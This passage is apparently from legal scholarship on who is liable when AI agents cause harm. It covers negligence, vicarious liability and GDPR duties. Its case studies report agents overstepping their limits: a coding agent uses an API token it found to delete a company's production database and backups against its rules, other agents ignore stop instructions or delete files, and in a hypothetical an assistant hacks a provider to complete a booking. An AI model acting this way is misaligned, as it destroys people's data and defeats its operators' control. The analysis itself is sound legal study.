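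Comparing an agent's action with what a competent person would have done tests the action, but in a negligence claim the court has to assess the deployer's care. A competent clerk wouldn't pay one invoice 40 times in a night. A firm whose agent does this may still have tested it well and had no reason to expect the error. If every mistake that no competent person would make counted as a breach, the firm would in effect be liable without fault. Juries might also judge agents too harshly, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes than a clerk can still make some that look absurd to a person. For work that nobody could do, such as watching 10,000 accounts at once, there may be no human to compare the agent with. The comparison is more useful for overall results, because a firm should have a good reason for using an agent that does more harm than a competent employee would.

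A court could instead compare the agent with other systems available at the time. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott has called a version of this standard the "reasonable computer". The standard works for tasks that no human performs, and it becomes stricter as technology improves. But a judge would depend heavily on experts and would need data about rival systems, which companies may keep private. If all the available agents behaved in the same dangerous way, a court using this standard would excuse the behavior, contrary to *The T.J. Hooper*. The court would also have to ignore better systems released between the accident and the trial.

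The comparison is fairer to both sides if it includes the model's permissions and human checks. An older model with access to one folder may be safer than the best model with access to a whole company's data. For claims against deployers, graduated oversight is the best starting point of the four because it addresses choices that deployers make. Comparisons with people and other systems can then help a court estimate the risk, and Htin's questions can help it decide whether an approval step gave any real protection.

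### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database its customers were using. The company's founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials.

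The agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an API token (a digital key that lets one program give commands to another) in an unrelated file and used it to send a delete command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Railway's system carried out the command without requiring confirmation. The volume contained the live database and its backups, and Crane said deleting it took nine seconds.

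The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and started to reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data. Its chief executive said this took 30 minutes once he had been in touch with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*).

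The rental companies had contracts with PocketOS, and their losses were mostly financial, so a negligence claim might fail before a court considered breach. If a rental company established a duty of care, the court would need to answer questions like these.

| Question | What the accounts establish | What is disputed or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Was the task suitable? | It was routine work in a test environment | PocketOS probably thought live data was out of reach |
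| Were permissions limited? | PocketOS created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete live data | Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens were available |
| Were backups separate? | The recent backups that PocketOS relied on disappeared with the volume | PocketOS seems not to have known that Railway also kept copies elsewhere |
| Did irreversible acts need approval? | Railway's system deleted the volume at once, and nobody at PocketOS approved the command | PocketOS may have let Cursor run such commands without asking |
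| Were there logs? | Crane published the exact command and the agent's later explanation | How complete the logs were is unknown |
| Could anyone stop it? | One command was enough, and the system offered no undo | A person watching would probably have been too slow |
| Had similar failures happened? | The press had reported several | Whether PocketOS knew of them is unknown |

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power and that users had asked for narrower ones for years. Railway's engineer disagreed (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). He listed tokens that covered a single workspace or project and said PocketOS's token covered its whole account, but conceded that the process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". The two accounts may be partly compatible, because most of Railway's options limited where a token worked,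 whereas Crane also wanted to limit what it could do. A token for the live project alone might still have been able to delete that project's data.

Some critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane replied, quoted in ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*. This is a weak legal answer, because a key in a file that an agent can read is in practice one of the agent's permissions. A careful software company would look for such keys before letting an agent work where it could read them. But Railway's unclear process helps explain why PocketOS thought this key was harmless.

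The backups are a bigger problem for PocketOS. Crane reported that Railway's documentation stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". A recent copy with another provider would have protected the company against hackers, hardware failures and employees' mistakes as well as AI agents. PocketOS could therefore have seen the value of a separate copy without foreseeing anything unusual about the agent, and hindsight does little to exaggerate that value. A separate copy would not have prevented the deletion, so not keeping one would make PocketOS responsible only for the disruption that a quick recovery would have avoided.

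PocketOS could point out in its defence that it used a leading model, gave the agent written safety rules and kept the task in a test environment. Crane called this "exactly what these vendors tell developers to do". That would help as evidence of custom, but it would not be conclusive. The rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git manages versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the rule may not have covered the deletion. Even a better rule would have been only an instruction, and Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

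The agent also wrote a long apology in which it admitted to guessing and breaking its rules. The apology should carry little weight as evidence of why the agent acted, and the recorded command is much better evidence. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems produce such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation.

Similar failures had made the news. Nine months earlier, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Replit's agent had deleted the database during a freeze on code changes. Crane listed several complaints about Cursor, including one from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent then ran more commands. He published this list after his own loss, so it doesn't prove what he knew before. But the test is what a reasonable software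 company would have known by April 2026, and such a company had good reason to expect that an agent might delete something important.

Surprise is an even weaker defence for anyone who deploys a coding agent now. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents includes the case (*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026), and Htin thinks this sort of record should put companies on notice. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reported that in September 2026 another coding agent deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes.

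Railway's own conduct would matter too. When a person deleted a volume through its website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing the data, but it applied no delay to commands sent by software until after the accident. US federal courts don't allow a later improvement as proof of negligence, because companies might then hesitate to make improvements. But the website delay existed before the accident. Like the radios on some tugs, it shows that the precaution was available and that someone in the industry considered it worthwhile.

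On these facts, a court could reasonably find that PocketOS was careless about its backups. Whether it was careless with the token is a closer question, because Railway's process was unclear. A finding against PocketOS would not clear the other companies, and a court could divide responsibility among them all. Little is publicly known about Cursor's role. When the data was recovered, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026), so the account of what the agent did inside PocketOS's systems comes mainly from Crane.

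### What ordinary users owe

A person who uses an agent for private errands is in a different position from a software company. The "reasonable non-technical user" IMDA's group had in mind is someone using a general-purpose agent that a company markets to the public. The group thought sorting users into finer grades of skill could be unwieldy, but noted that the law can vary its expectations, as it does for executive and non-executive company directors.

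English courts have judged some amateurs by an amateur's standard and held others to a higher one. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a visitor fell when a door handle fitted by the householder came off in his hand. The Court of Appeal compared the householder with a reasonably competent amateur carpenter, not a professional, and found that he had taken enough care. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the same court required a learner driver to meet the standard of a competent, experienced one. But cars can seriously injure strangers, and drivers must have insurance. Using a personal AI assistant to book a class is more like fitting a door handle. A user who turns off an agent's protections and sends it into other people's systems is closer to the learner driver.

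A reasonable non-technical user would probably leave the default protections on, heed prominent warnings and read a request before approving a purchase. She might also limit the agent's spending, as Alice did by giving her assistant a card with a payment limit. She would not know how to check what an API token can do, and she could not be expected to watch the agent constantly, a burden that IMDA's group thought would grow as agents took on more tasks.

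An ordinary user can keep backups. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them because the storage service Dropbox had kept earlier versions that Claude couldn't reach (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). Baude risked only his own work, but a court could reasonably expect someone who lets an agent edit other people's files to have similar backups.

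A business should not be held to the lower standard that applies to consumers just because it lacks technical staff. If nobody at a small letting agency understands what its AI agent can do with tenants' deposits, the agency can get advice, buy a product with narrower permissions or keep doing the work by hand. The standard should depend on what the agent is being used for. A bookkeeper who uses the same AI agent to book her own holiday and to pay her clients' bills owes the clients the care of a competent bookkeeper.

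A lower standard for consumers makes their victims less likely to be compensated. If Alice took as much care as a reasonable non-technical user would, the cloud provider's customers can't recover their losses from her. That result is easier to accept if the company that sold her the assistant has to do more, such as building an approval step that the agent can't skip.

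## Whether a deployer answers for an agent as an employer does for an employee

Suppose a human caretaker turns off the heating in the wrong building during the frost. If he was careless, the management firm that employs him must compensate the bookseller, even if it chose him well, trained him and checked his work. If an AI agent makes the same mistake, the bookseller has to prove that the firm itself was careless. Some legal scholars would remove this difference by making deployers answer for their agents as employers do for their staff.

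### How vicarious liability works

Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, divides vicarious liability into three elements: someone commits a tort, that person is the defendant's employee, and the tort happens in the course of employment. English courts also accept relationships "akin to employment", and ask whether the wrong was closely connected with the work the defendant had authorised.

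The bookseller's claim against the firm can fail on any of these conditions. If a hidden fault in the controls misled the caretaker, and a careful person would have made the same mistake, he has not committed a tort. If the person at the controls was a self-employed heating engineer, the bookseller would normally have to sue him instead of the firm. If the caretaker flooded her shop while doing a private job for a friend at the weekend, he was not acting in the course of his employment.

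The classic test for the course of employment comes from *Joel v Morison* (1834), in which a servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian. A master is liable if the driver makes a detour while on the master's business, but not if the driver is on "a frolic of his own". Forbidding the conduct does not protect the employer. In *Limpus* (1862), the London General Omnibus Company had to pay after one of its drivers pulled across the path of a rival bus and overturned the bus. The company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses, but it was still liable because the driver was doing his job.

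The employer need not have foreseen the particular act either. Huberman discusses *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), in which a drunk Coast Guard sailor turned wheels on the wall of a dry dock for no apparent reason, and his ship fell against the dock and damaged it. The court held the government liable because its crew regularly crossed the dock drunk, so such damage was a risk of running the ship. If the sailor had broken something in the street on his way back, the government would not have been liable. In England, the supermarket chain Morrisons escaped liability in 2020 for an employee who had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he did it out of a grudge against the company.

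Courts have given several reasons for holding employers liable for their employees' wrongs. In a 2012 case about abuse at a Catholic school, the UK Supreme Court said that an employer usually controls the employee, benefits from the work, creates the risk by assigning it, and is more likely to have money or insurance. Employers can also spread a loss by raising their prices a little, while a victim would bear all of it. The court has since given less weight to control, because skilled employees such as hospital surgeons decide for themselves how to do their work. It has also given less weight to wealth, because being able to pay is not in itself a reason to be liable for someone else's mistake.

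None of these reasons depends on whether the employer was careless, so an employer can be vicariously liable whatever precautions it took. If vicarious liability applied to the payments firm's agent, a court would ask whether a wrong payment counted as a tort and, if it did, hold the firm liable. The court would not have to decide whether the firm should review 500 payments or all 10,000.

### Why English law does not extend the rule to software

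An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee is liable, and software cannot commit a tort. For this reason, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does. However, Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that an employer is still vicariously liable if a human employee commits a wrong while using AI, as with any other tool.

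Gabriel Weil points out that under such rules an agent can do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and it's possible that nobody is liable. If Alice's assistant had been human, the cloud provider could have sued the assistant, and perhaps the assistant's employer, for the hack.

Oddly, the taskforce's position could also let a firm reduce its liability by removing human approval. If an employee of the management firm carelessly approves the agent's request to turn off the heating, the firm is vicariously liable for her carelessness. If the firm abolishes her job and lets the agent act alone, it no longer has an employee whose carelessness it must answer for. The bookseller would then have to argue that abolishing the job was itself negligent, and might lose if reviewers catch few errors.

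English law holds some defendants liable without fault through non-delegable duties. The holder of such a duty remains liable for its performance, whoever or whatever carries it out. Mishcon de Reya report that the taskforce added this point in its final statement, giving as examples an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. If an AI system causes harm that the defendant had a duty to protect against, the defendant is likely to be liable even if using the system was reasonable. An NHS trust therefore could not defend itself by blaming a defect in its diagnostic software.

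These duties cover few relationships. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old suffered a severe brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court decided that the council would be liable if the contractor's staff had been careless. Lord Sumption limited the principle to claimants who, like patients and pupils, are vulnerable, are already in the defendant's care and have no control over how the defendant arranges it. The bookseller would not qualify, because she is only a neighbour.

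*Woodland* also required the contractor to have been negligent. When software does the work, there is no negligent contractor, so a court would have to judge whether the treatment itself fell below the standard the patient was entitled to. The taskforce's conclusion makes most sense if courts are willing to do that.

### The argument for treating agents like employees

Huberman finds it inconsistent that someone who does a task personally can be liable for an accident, while someone who deploys a machine to do the same task may not be. He proposes that the law classify autonomous machines as "pure legal agents". They would have no rights or duties of their own, but their actions could make their deployers liable. A court would compare the machine's outward behaviour with how a reasonable person would behave. If the machine fell short in the course of its deployment, the deployer would have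 to pay.

If a deployer answered for an agent as an employer does for an employee, the deployer's own care would not matter. A firm whose agent paid one invoice 40 times would be liable however well it had tested the agent, because no competent clerk would do that. The payments firm would become liable for most of the 14,000 euros a year in losses that its reasonable precautions do not prevent, provided the payees could also overcome the usual obstacles to claiming financial loss. It would not be liable if the agent sent money to a forged account that would have fooled any careful clerk.

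Most of the reasons for vicarious liability apply to businesses that deploy agents. They benefit from the agent's work, they choose to expose other people to its mistakes, and they can insure themselves or raise prices. The reasons are weaker for Alice, who has no customers to share the cost with. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two American law professors, argue for the related principle that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

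The comparison with employment is imperfect. Employees agree to work for their employers and owe them loyalty, whereas software does neither. Huberman replies that the law requires agreement and loyalty only because people have interests of their own, which machines lack. An employee is also personally liable for a tort he commits at work, and the employer has a right, seldom used, to recover the damages it paid from him. A deployer can't recover anything from software, so it would need a claim against the developer, which the developer's terms may exclude.

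He concedes that legislators could distribute the costs of accidents fairly through regulation instead. He was also writing before today's office agents existed, and had in mind physical machines such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. The hardest part of his proposal for a court would be holding that something without legal duties has committed a tort. A statute could avoid this by making a deployer liable whenever an agent does something that would be a tort if an employee did it.

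Daniel Gervais and John Nay proposed another solution in the journal *Science* in 2023, which was to give AI agents a legal form, such as a company, that could commit a tort and be sued for it. But the company might have no money to compensate the bookseller unless the law also required it to hold capital or insurance.

### Doubts about the comparison

Scholars often turn to agency law, in which an "agent" is a person, such as an employee, who acts for another person, the "principal". In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify problems with AI agents, but doubts that the usual solutions will work. A company can encourage a sales representative to be careful by paying a bonus or threatening dismissal. Software doesn't respond to either unless it is built to, and an agent built to pursue its own financial interests might be less loyal.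 Pay and dismissal also mainly address bad motives, while AI agents often fail because they lack the competence for a task.

Kolt is also sceptical about monitoring. Agents can outpace their supervisors, and for some work, such as business decisions, it is hard to tell good performance from bad. Using other AI agents as monitors may help, but those monitors can fail in the same ways.

These points weaken one reason for making employers pay, which is that they can influence how their staff behave. But deployers have some means of control that employers lack. The management firm can run an agent through 1,000 simulated frosts before deploying it and make it impossible for the agent to set a temperature below 12 degrees, neither of which it can do with a human employee.

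Another objection is that the deployer isn't the only one instructing the agent. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) calls developers "shadow principals", who have a persistent but largely hidden influence over what an agent does for its user. She concludes that lawyers should adapt agency law to deal with them, not abandon it. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes how this influence works. One company trains the model, another may host it and add instructions, and a third builds the product around it, all before the user types anything. When instructions conflict, the developer's can override the user's for reasons of safety or security. A deployer therefore may not have the final authority over an agent that an employer normally has over its employees.

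Existing law can divide liability in some cases of shared control. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate crawled through ducting in a factory, broke part of the sprinkler system and caused a flood. One company employed him, and a fitter working for another was directing his work. The Court of Appeal held both companies vicariously liable and made each pay half, because each was entitled to stop him working carelessly. A court or legislature could divide liability for an AI agent between deployer and developer in the same way. Setting the shares would be harder, because a developer's influence is spread across millions of tasks and it has no supervisor present at each one.

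### The independent-contractor paradox

Vicarious liability normally doesn't extend to independent contractors. If the management firm hires a self-employed plumber and he carelessly floods the bookshop, he is liable and the firm usually isn't. Courts distinguish employees from contractors mainly by how much the hirer controls the work. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard American summary of this area, treats a worker as an employee if the hirer controls how the job is done or has the right to. Courts may also consider who supplies the equipment, whether the worker can hire helpers, and who stands to profit or lose money.

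This test gives a perverse result for AI agents. If the firm's agent proposes each heating change and waits for approval, the firm controls how the agent works, so the agent resembles an employee. If the firm tells the agent to keep the buildings warm as cheaply as possible and leaves it alone all winter, the firm has specified only a result, as a customer does with a contractor. The firm would be less likely to pay in the second case, even though the bookseller is at greater risk. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

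Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, largely accepts the comparison with contractors but moves the liability to someone else. In one of his examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Because the agent chose how to pursue the goal Heyneman had set, Yao thinks that he should not automatically be liable, and that responsibility may fall on whoever let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step.

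Yao compares an agent that abandons the user's goal for a new one to an employee on a frolic. The user is then no longer responsible, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. To decide whether the agent had abandoned the user's goal, a court would examine its log for a chain of steps connecting the harmful act to that goal.

Yao's approach avoids the paradox for private users like Heyneman without leaving victims unprotected. Its implications are less clear for a business that sets its own agent's permissions, because the business is both the user who chose the goal and the deployer who chose the limits. Yao would allow for this, since he says knowingly putting an agent into an autonomous mode can increase a user's share of the blame. His approach also depends on logs that a potential defendant usually controls. He would let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence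 of defective design.

The comparison with a frolic is weaker. An employee on a frolic is going about his private life, which is a reason for the law to separate his conduct from his employer's business. An agent has no private life, and it acts only through accounts and tools that somebody gave it for work.

Alice's assistant hacked the cloud provider to finish the booking, and whether she is liable depends on which comparison a court chooses. On Huberman's approach, the hack looks like the bus driver's obstruction of a rival, a prohibited way of doing an authorised task, so Alice would be liable as the deployer. On Yao's approach, the hack was a means the agent chose, so Alice would be liable only if she had controlled or approved it.

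### Replies to the paradox

One reply is that courts should consider whether a deployer has the right to control an agent, not how often it uses that right. Chang (2026) makes this argument in *Algorithm as Agent* about companies that use AI to screen job applicants. According to the Restatement's comments, "all employers retain a right of control, however infrequently exercised". A company that never reviews its screening software's decisions can still override them, reconfigure the software or cancel the contract. Likewise, the management firm could have stopped its heating agent on any day of the winter.

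This reply is only partly convincing. A customer can also dismiss a plumber or tell him to stop, so these powers don't distinguish an employee from a contractor. Chang acknowledges that some courts require much more control before treating an agent as an employee. His own argument needs only the lower threshold, because the statute he discusses covers any agent of an employer.

A more persuasive argument starts from the reason the law excuses people who hire contractors. A plumber runs his own business, sets his own prices and can buy his own insurance, and the bookseller can sue him. An AI agent has no business and no money, so if its deployer is excused too, the bookseller may have nobody to sue. Courts do sometimes apply the exception when the contractor can't pay. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), the bank was not liable for sexual assaults that a doctor had allegedly committed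 while examining job applicants for it, although he had died and his estate was gone. Unlike an AI agent, though, the doctor was a person who had owed the applicants a duty.

The table shows what the bookseller would have to prove against the firm in each situation.

| Who or what turned off the heating | What she must prove | Does the firm's own care matter? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's employee | He was careless in the course of his work | No |
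| An independent contractor | The firm was careless, for instance in choosing him | Yes |
| An agent, after an employee approved the change | The employee was careless, or the firm was | Not if the employee was careless |
| An agent acting alone, on the UK taskforce's view | The firm was careless | Yes |
| An agent acting alone, on Huberman's proposal | The agent did worse than a reasonable person would have | No |

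### Choosing and supervising an agent

People who hire contractors still owe a duty of their own. In *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club* (2003), an English cricket club hired a stunt team with no liability insurance to put on a pyrotechnic display, and an unpaid helper was badly hurt. The club had to pay because it had not taken reasonable care to choose a competent and insured contractor. In the United States, the Restatement similarly makes a principal liable for harm caused by its own negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

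This duty removes much of the paradox because it doesn't depend on whether an AI agent is more like an employee or a contractor. It also becomes more demanding as autonomy grows. A firm that plans to approve every heating change can choose an agent with a modest record, since a person may catch its mistakes, but one that plans to leave the agent alone all winter relies much more on its original choice. It should find out how the agent behaves in freezing weather, what faults the developer has disclosed and whether the agent stays within temperature limits.

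The duty continues after the agent starts work. An employer who keeps a driver after three drunken accidents is careless, even if the driver's record was clean when he applied. A deployer who ignores an agent's repeated errors is in the same position. A supplier can also change the software after the deployer has tested it. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, warns that the product an employer configured may not be the one it is now running. An employer would notice if a different person turned up for work, but a deployer may not notice a new model, so it needs to know when updates happen and repeat its most important tests.

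Negligent selection and supervision are forms of negligence, so a deployer who takes care in both is not liable for harm the agent causes anyway. Kolt also questions whether the requirement of foreseeable harm suits agents whose behaviour is so unpredictable. He would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The first criterion would place considerable liability on a deployer who set the agent's permissions, but a large developer will often have more resources than a small letting agency.

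### Decisions about chatbots, summaries and hiring software

Courts have already held businesses responsible for what their systems produce, usually without relying on vicarious liability. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

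Air Canada implied in its defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal didn't explain how much care would have been enough, so in practice the decision comes close to making the airline liable for any false answer a customer reasonably relies on. The decision concerned a small claim and does not bind other courts. Moffatt also had a much easier case as a customer than a stranger would have.

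The UK taskforce reached a similar view about chatbots. According to Freshfields, a business is more likely to be liable if it presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf, adopts what the chatbot produces or publishes it without adequate oversight. Mishcon de Reya explain that liability for defamation depends on whether the business participated in or authorised the publication. This is more likely if the business deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public or manually reviews the output first, so human review can increase a deployer's risk of liability for defamation.

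In 2026 a German court attributed the content of the AI summaries that accompany Google's search results to Google. Google both develops and deploys that system, so the ruling is a weaker guide for a business that uses another company's model.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court in San Francisco, concerns the supplier of a system that other businesses use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. He was rejected every time, often within minutes. He sued Workday for discrimination rather than the employers. Federal employment law treats "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and in July 2024 the court allowed his case to continue on the theory that Workday was such an agent. Because this theory treats the company as the agent, the court did not have to decide whether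 software can be an agent.

The court contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the program's maker has no part in the decision. Workday's software allegedly took part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. This reverses the contractor paradox, at least for suppliers, because the case against a supplier grows stronger as its system makes more of the decision. Strydom notes that when an employer sets the criteria itself, the court treats the screening as the employer's own act.

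The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In May 2025 it let the age claims proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join, and in June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). In November Workday opposed the applicants' attempt to turn the case into a full class action. It also asked the court to break up the age collective, which has about 15,000 members (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

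In May 2026 the court in the case held that Workday could keep its bias tests of one screening tool confidential, because its lawyers had used the results to give legal advice. An employer accused of choosing the tool carelessly may therefore be unable to rely on the supplier's tests and need its own evidence.

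## What data protection law demands when an agent handles personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires any business whose AI agent handles personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, to be able to prove that its precautions were suitable. An employer that uses screening software must therefore gather evidence about it before anyone sues. The UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU, and has since changed parts of it.

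### Who the controller is

Article 4(7) of the GDPR defines the controller as whoever "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data, alone or with others. Processing covers almost any use of the data, from reading to deletion. An AI agent can't be a controller because only a person or an organisation can be one.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on AI agents in January 2026. Its main legal chapter, *Data protection and privacy risks*, predicts that some organisations will blame their agents for errors, but says that agents are not legal entities and that the organisations remain responsible. The ICO describes reports in this series as early thinking, not guidance or formal regulatory expectations. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, takes the same view of responsibility. Its *Agentic Artificial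 Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) treats an agent as one of the means a controller chooses, like any other computer system.

A deployer is a controller because it decides whether to use an agent at all and how much risk to tolerate. This holds even when the agent picks its own sources and tools, and so might seem to determine some of the means itself. The ICO accepts that deployers lose full control as agents become more autonomous, but they still make those two decisions.

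The roles of the other companies involved are less clear, and the ICO lists this uncertainty among the new risks that agents create. A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties. The AEPD suggests asking what the relationship would be if the controller did the same work without an agent. If an agent sends a customer's letter to an outside language model for translation, the model's provider is a processor. If a clinic's agent sends a bill to a patient's insurer, the insurer is a controller in its own right. A website where the agent looks up opening hours, without identifying anyone, has no role.

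A provider that also uses the data for its own purposes, such as training its models, becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. An agent can also create relationships nobody planned, for instance by accepting a website's terms in return for access. The AEPD therefore wants controllers to document where the data goes and to stop agents from giving consent automatically without some control.

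### Purposes, access and proof

Article 5 sets out the basic principles. A controller needs a specific purpose, may use only the data the purpose requires, and must keep the data accurate and secure. Article 5(2) adds accountability, which means the controller is responsible for complying with these principles and must be able to show that it does.

Agents make the rule about purposes harder to follow because they are most useful with open-ended goals. The ICO sees a risk that organisations will define their purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do. The management firm's stated purpose of "managing our buildings" could seem to cover both booking a plumber and profiling each tenant's habits, while "arranging repairs that tenants request" would cover only the booking. The narrower purpose also helps the firm set the agent's permissions, since arranging repairs requires a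 tenant's address but not her payment history.

Some of the people the ICO consulted wanted users to choose in advance what an agent can see, and perhaps to give it more access once it has worked well. Others preferred to give it more information from the start, because context improves its performance. The ICO accepts that context can be useful but says that organisations should not grant access to information just because it might be useful in future. A deployer who follows that advice will widen permissions gradually, as the payments firm would while gathering evidence about its agent's error rate.

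An agent with access to a whole database should still copy only the data it needs. In an example from the AEPD, an organisation needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list, or it could ask the organiser about that one person. Asking uses less data, whether a person or an agent does it. An agent left to choose its own method may download the list, so the controller has to prevent that through the agent's instructions or, more reliably, its permissions.

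Accuracy is also harder to maintain when an agent chooses its own sources. The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose agent judges a prospective tenant's reliability from incorrect information. If the agent used only approved sources, the company could trace the error. A future agent might draw on a vast number of datasets and add its own inferences, so that nobody could find the error even though the tenant has a right to have it corrected. An error stored in the agent's memory could also affect many other decisions.

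### Precautions that rise with the risk

Under Article 24, a controller must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to comply with the regulation. What is appropriate depends on the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and on how likely and severe the risks to people are. Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into a system both when they choose it and while they use it, and Article 32 covers security. Under both, what is appropriate also depends on the state of the art and the cost of the measures. Likelihood, severity and cost are close to the variables in the Learned Hand test, although the regulation doesn't combine them in a formula.

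None of these articles mentions autonomy, but an agent's autonomy can affect the risk. The AEPD says adding an agent requires a new round of risk management, even though the agent may reduce some risks as well as create others. It also says the controller must decide how much autonomy the agent has in each use, and that this decision must be justified, "evidence-based, and documented". An agent may work alone where the possible impact is low, but high-risk processing requires human intervention at many points.

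This comes close to a duty to justify autonomy in advance. Under negligence law, the management firm has to defend its decision to leave an agent unsupervised only if someone suffers harm and sues, whereas a data protection regulator can ask for the reasons before anything has gone wrong. The AEPD's document is guidance and doesn't bind a court, but Articles 5(2) and 24 already require controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance. Article 24 also requires them to review their measures when necessary, which would clearly include when they remove a human check or switch to a new model.

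Some of the AEPD's recommended measures don't depend on a supervisor's attention. They include limiting which services an agent can use, making its actions reversible, controlling when updates take effect, and stopping it automatically if it starts to access data in bulk.

Security under the GDPR includes protecting data from accidents. The regulation defines a personal data breach to include accidental loss or destruction as well as leaks. If the GDPR had applied to the PocketOS deletion, the loss of the rental companies' customer records would have been a breach even though no outsider saw them. Article 32 also lists the ability to restore data promptly among the measures that may be appropriate, so a company could be legally required to keep a separate backup.

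### The hack of the Bulgarian tax agency

In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that personal data from them was online. The breach affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman claimed 1,000 leva, about 510 euros, because she feared that someone might misuse her data, or blackmail or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

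The CJEU's ruling in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) partly favoured each side. The court held that a breach doesn't by itself prove that a controller's security was inappropriate, because the GDPR aims to reduce risk and "in no way purports to eliminate" it. If every breach proved a failure, the controller's right to show that its measures were appropriate would have no effect.

The controller has to prove that its safeguards were adequate. A claimant usually can't see inside the controller's systems, and the CJEU reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if claimants had to prove what was wrong with them. Suppose an agent emails one tenant's medical details to another, and the evidence leaves a judge unable to decide whether the firm's safeguards were adequate. The firm would lose under the GDPR, though it would win an ordinary negligence claim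 on the same evidence.

The ruling also affects what counts as proof. National courts must first identify the risks, including their likelihood and severity, and then examine whether the measures suited those risks. They must look at how the controller applied the measures and what effect the measures had in practice, so a well-written policy isn't enough. Courts don't always need an expert's report, and they can't treat one as automatically settling the matter. A firm that claims to supervise its agent would therefore need evidence of how the supervision worked, such as how many planted errors its reviewers caught.

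The court was less clear about how much security is enough. It accepted that cost matters, but it also said that controllers should be encouraged to do "everything in their power" to prevent unlawful processing. Taken literally, that is more than reasonable care. But Article 32 refers to cost, which suggests that a controller still doesn't have to take a precaution whose cost is out of proportion to the risk.

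### Impact assessments

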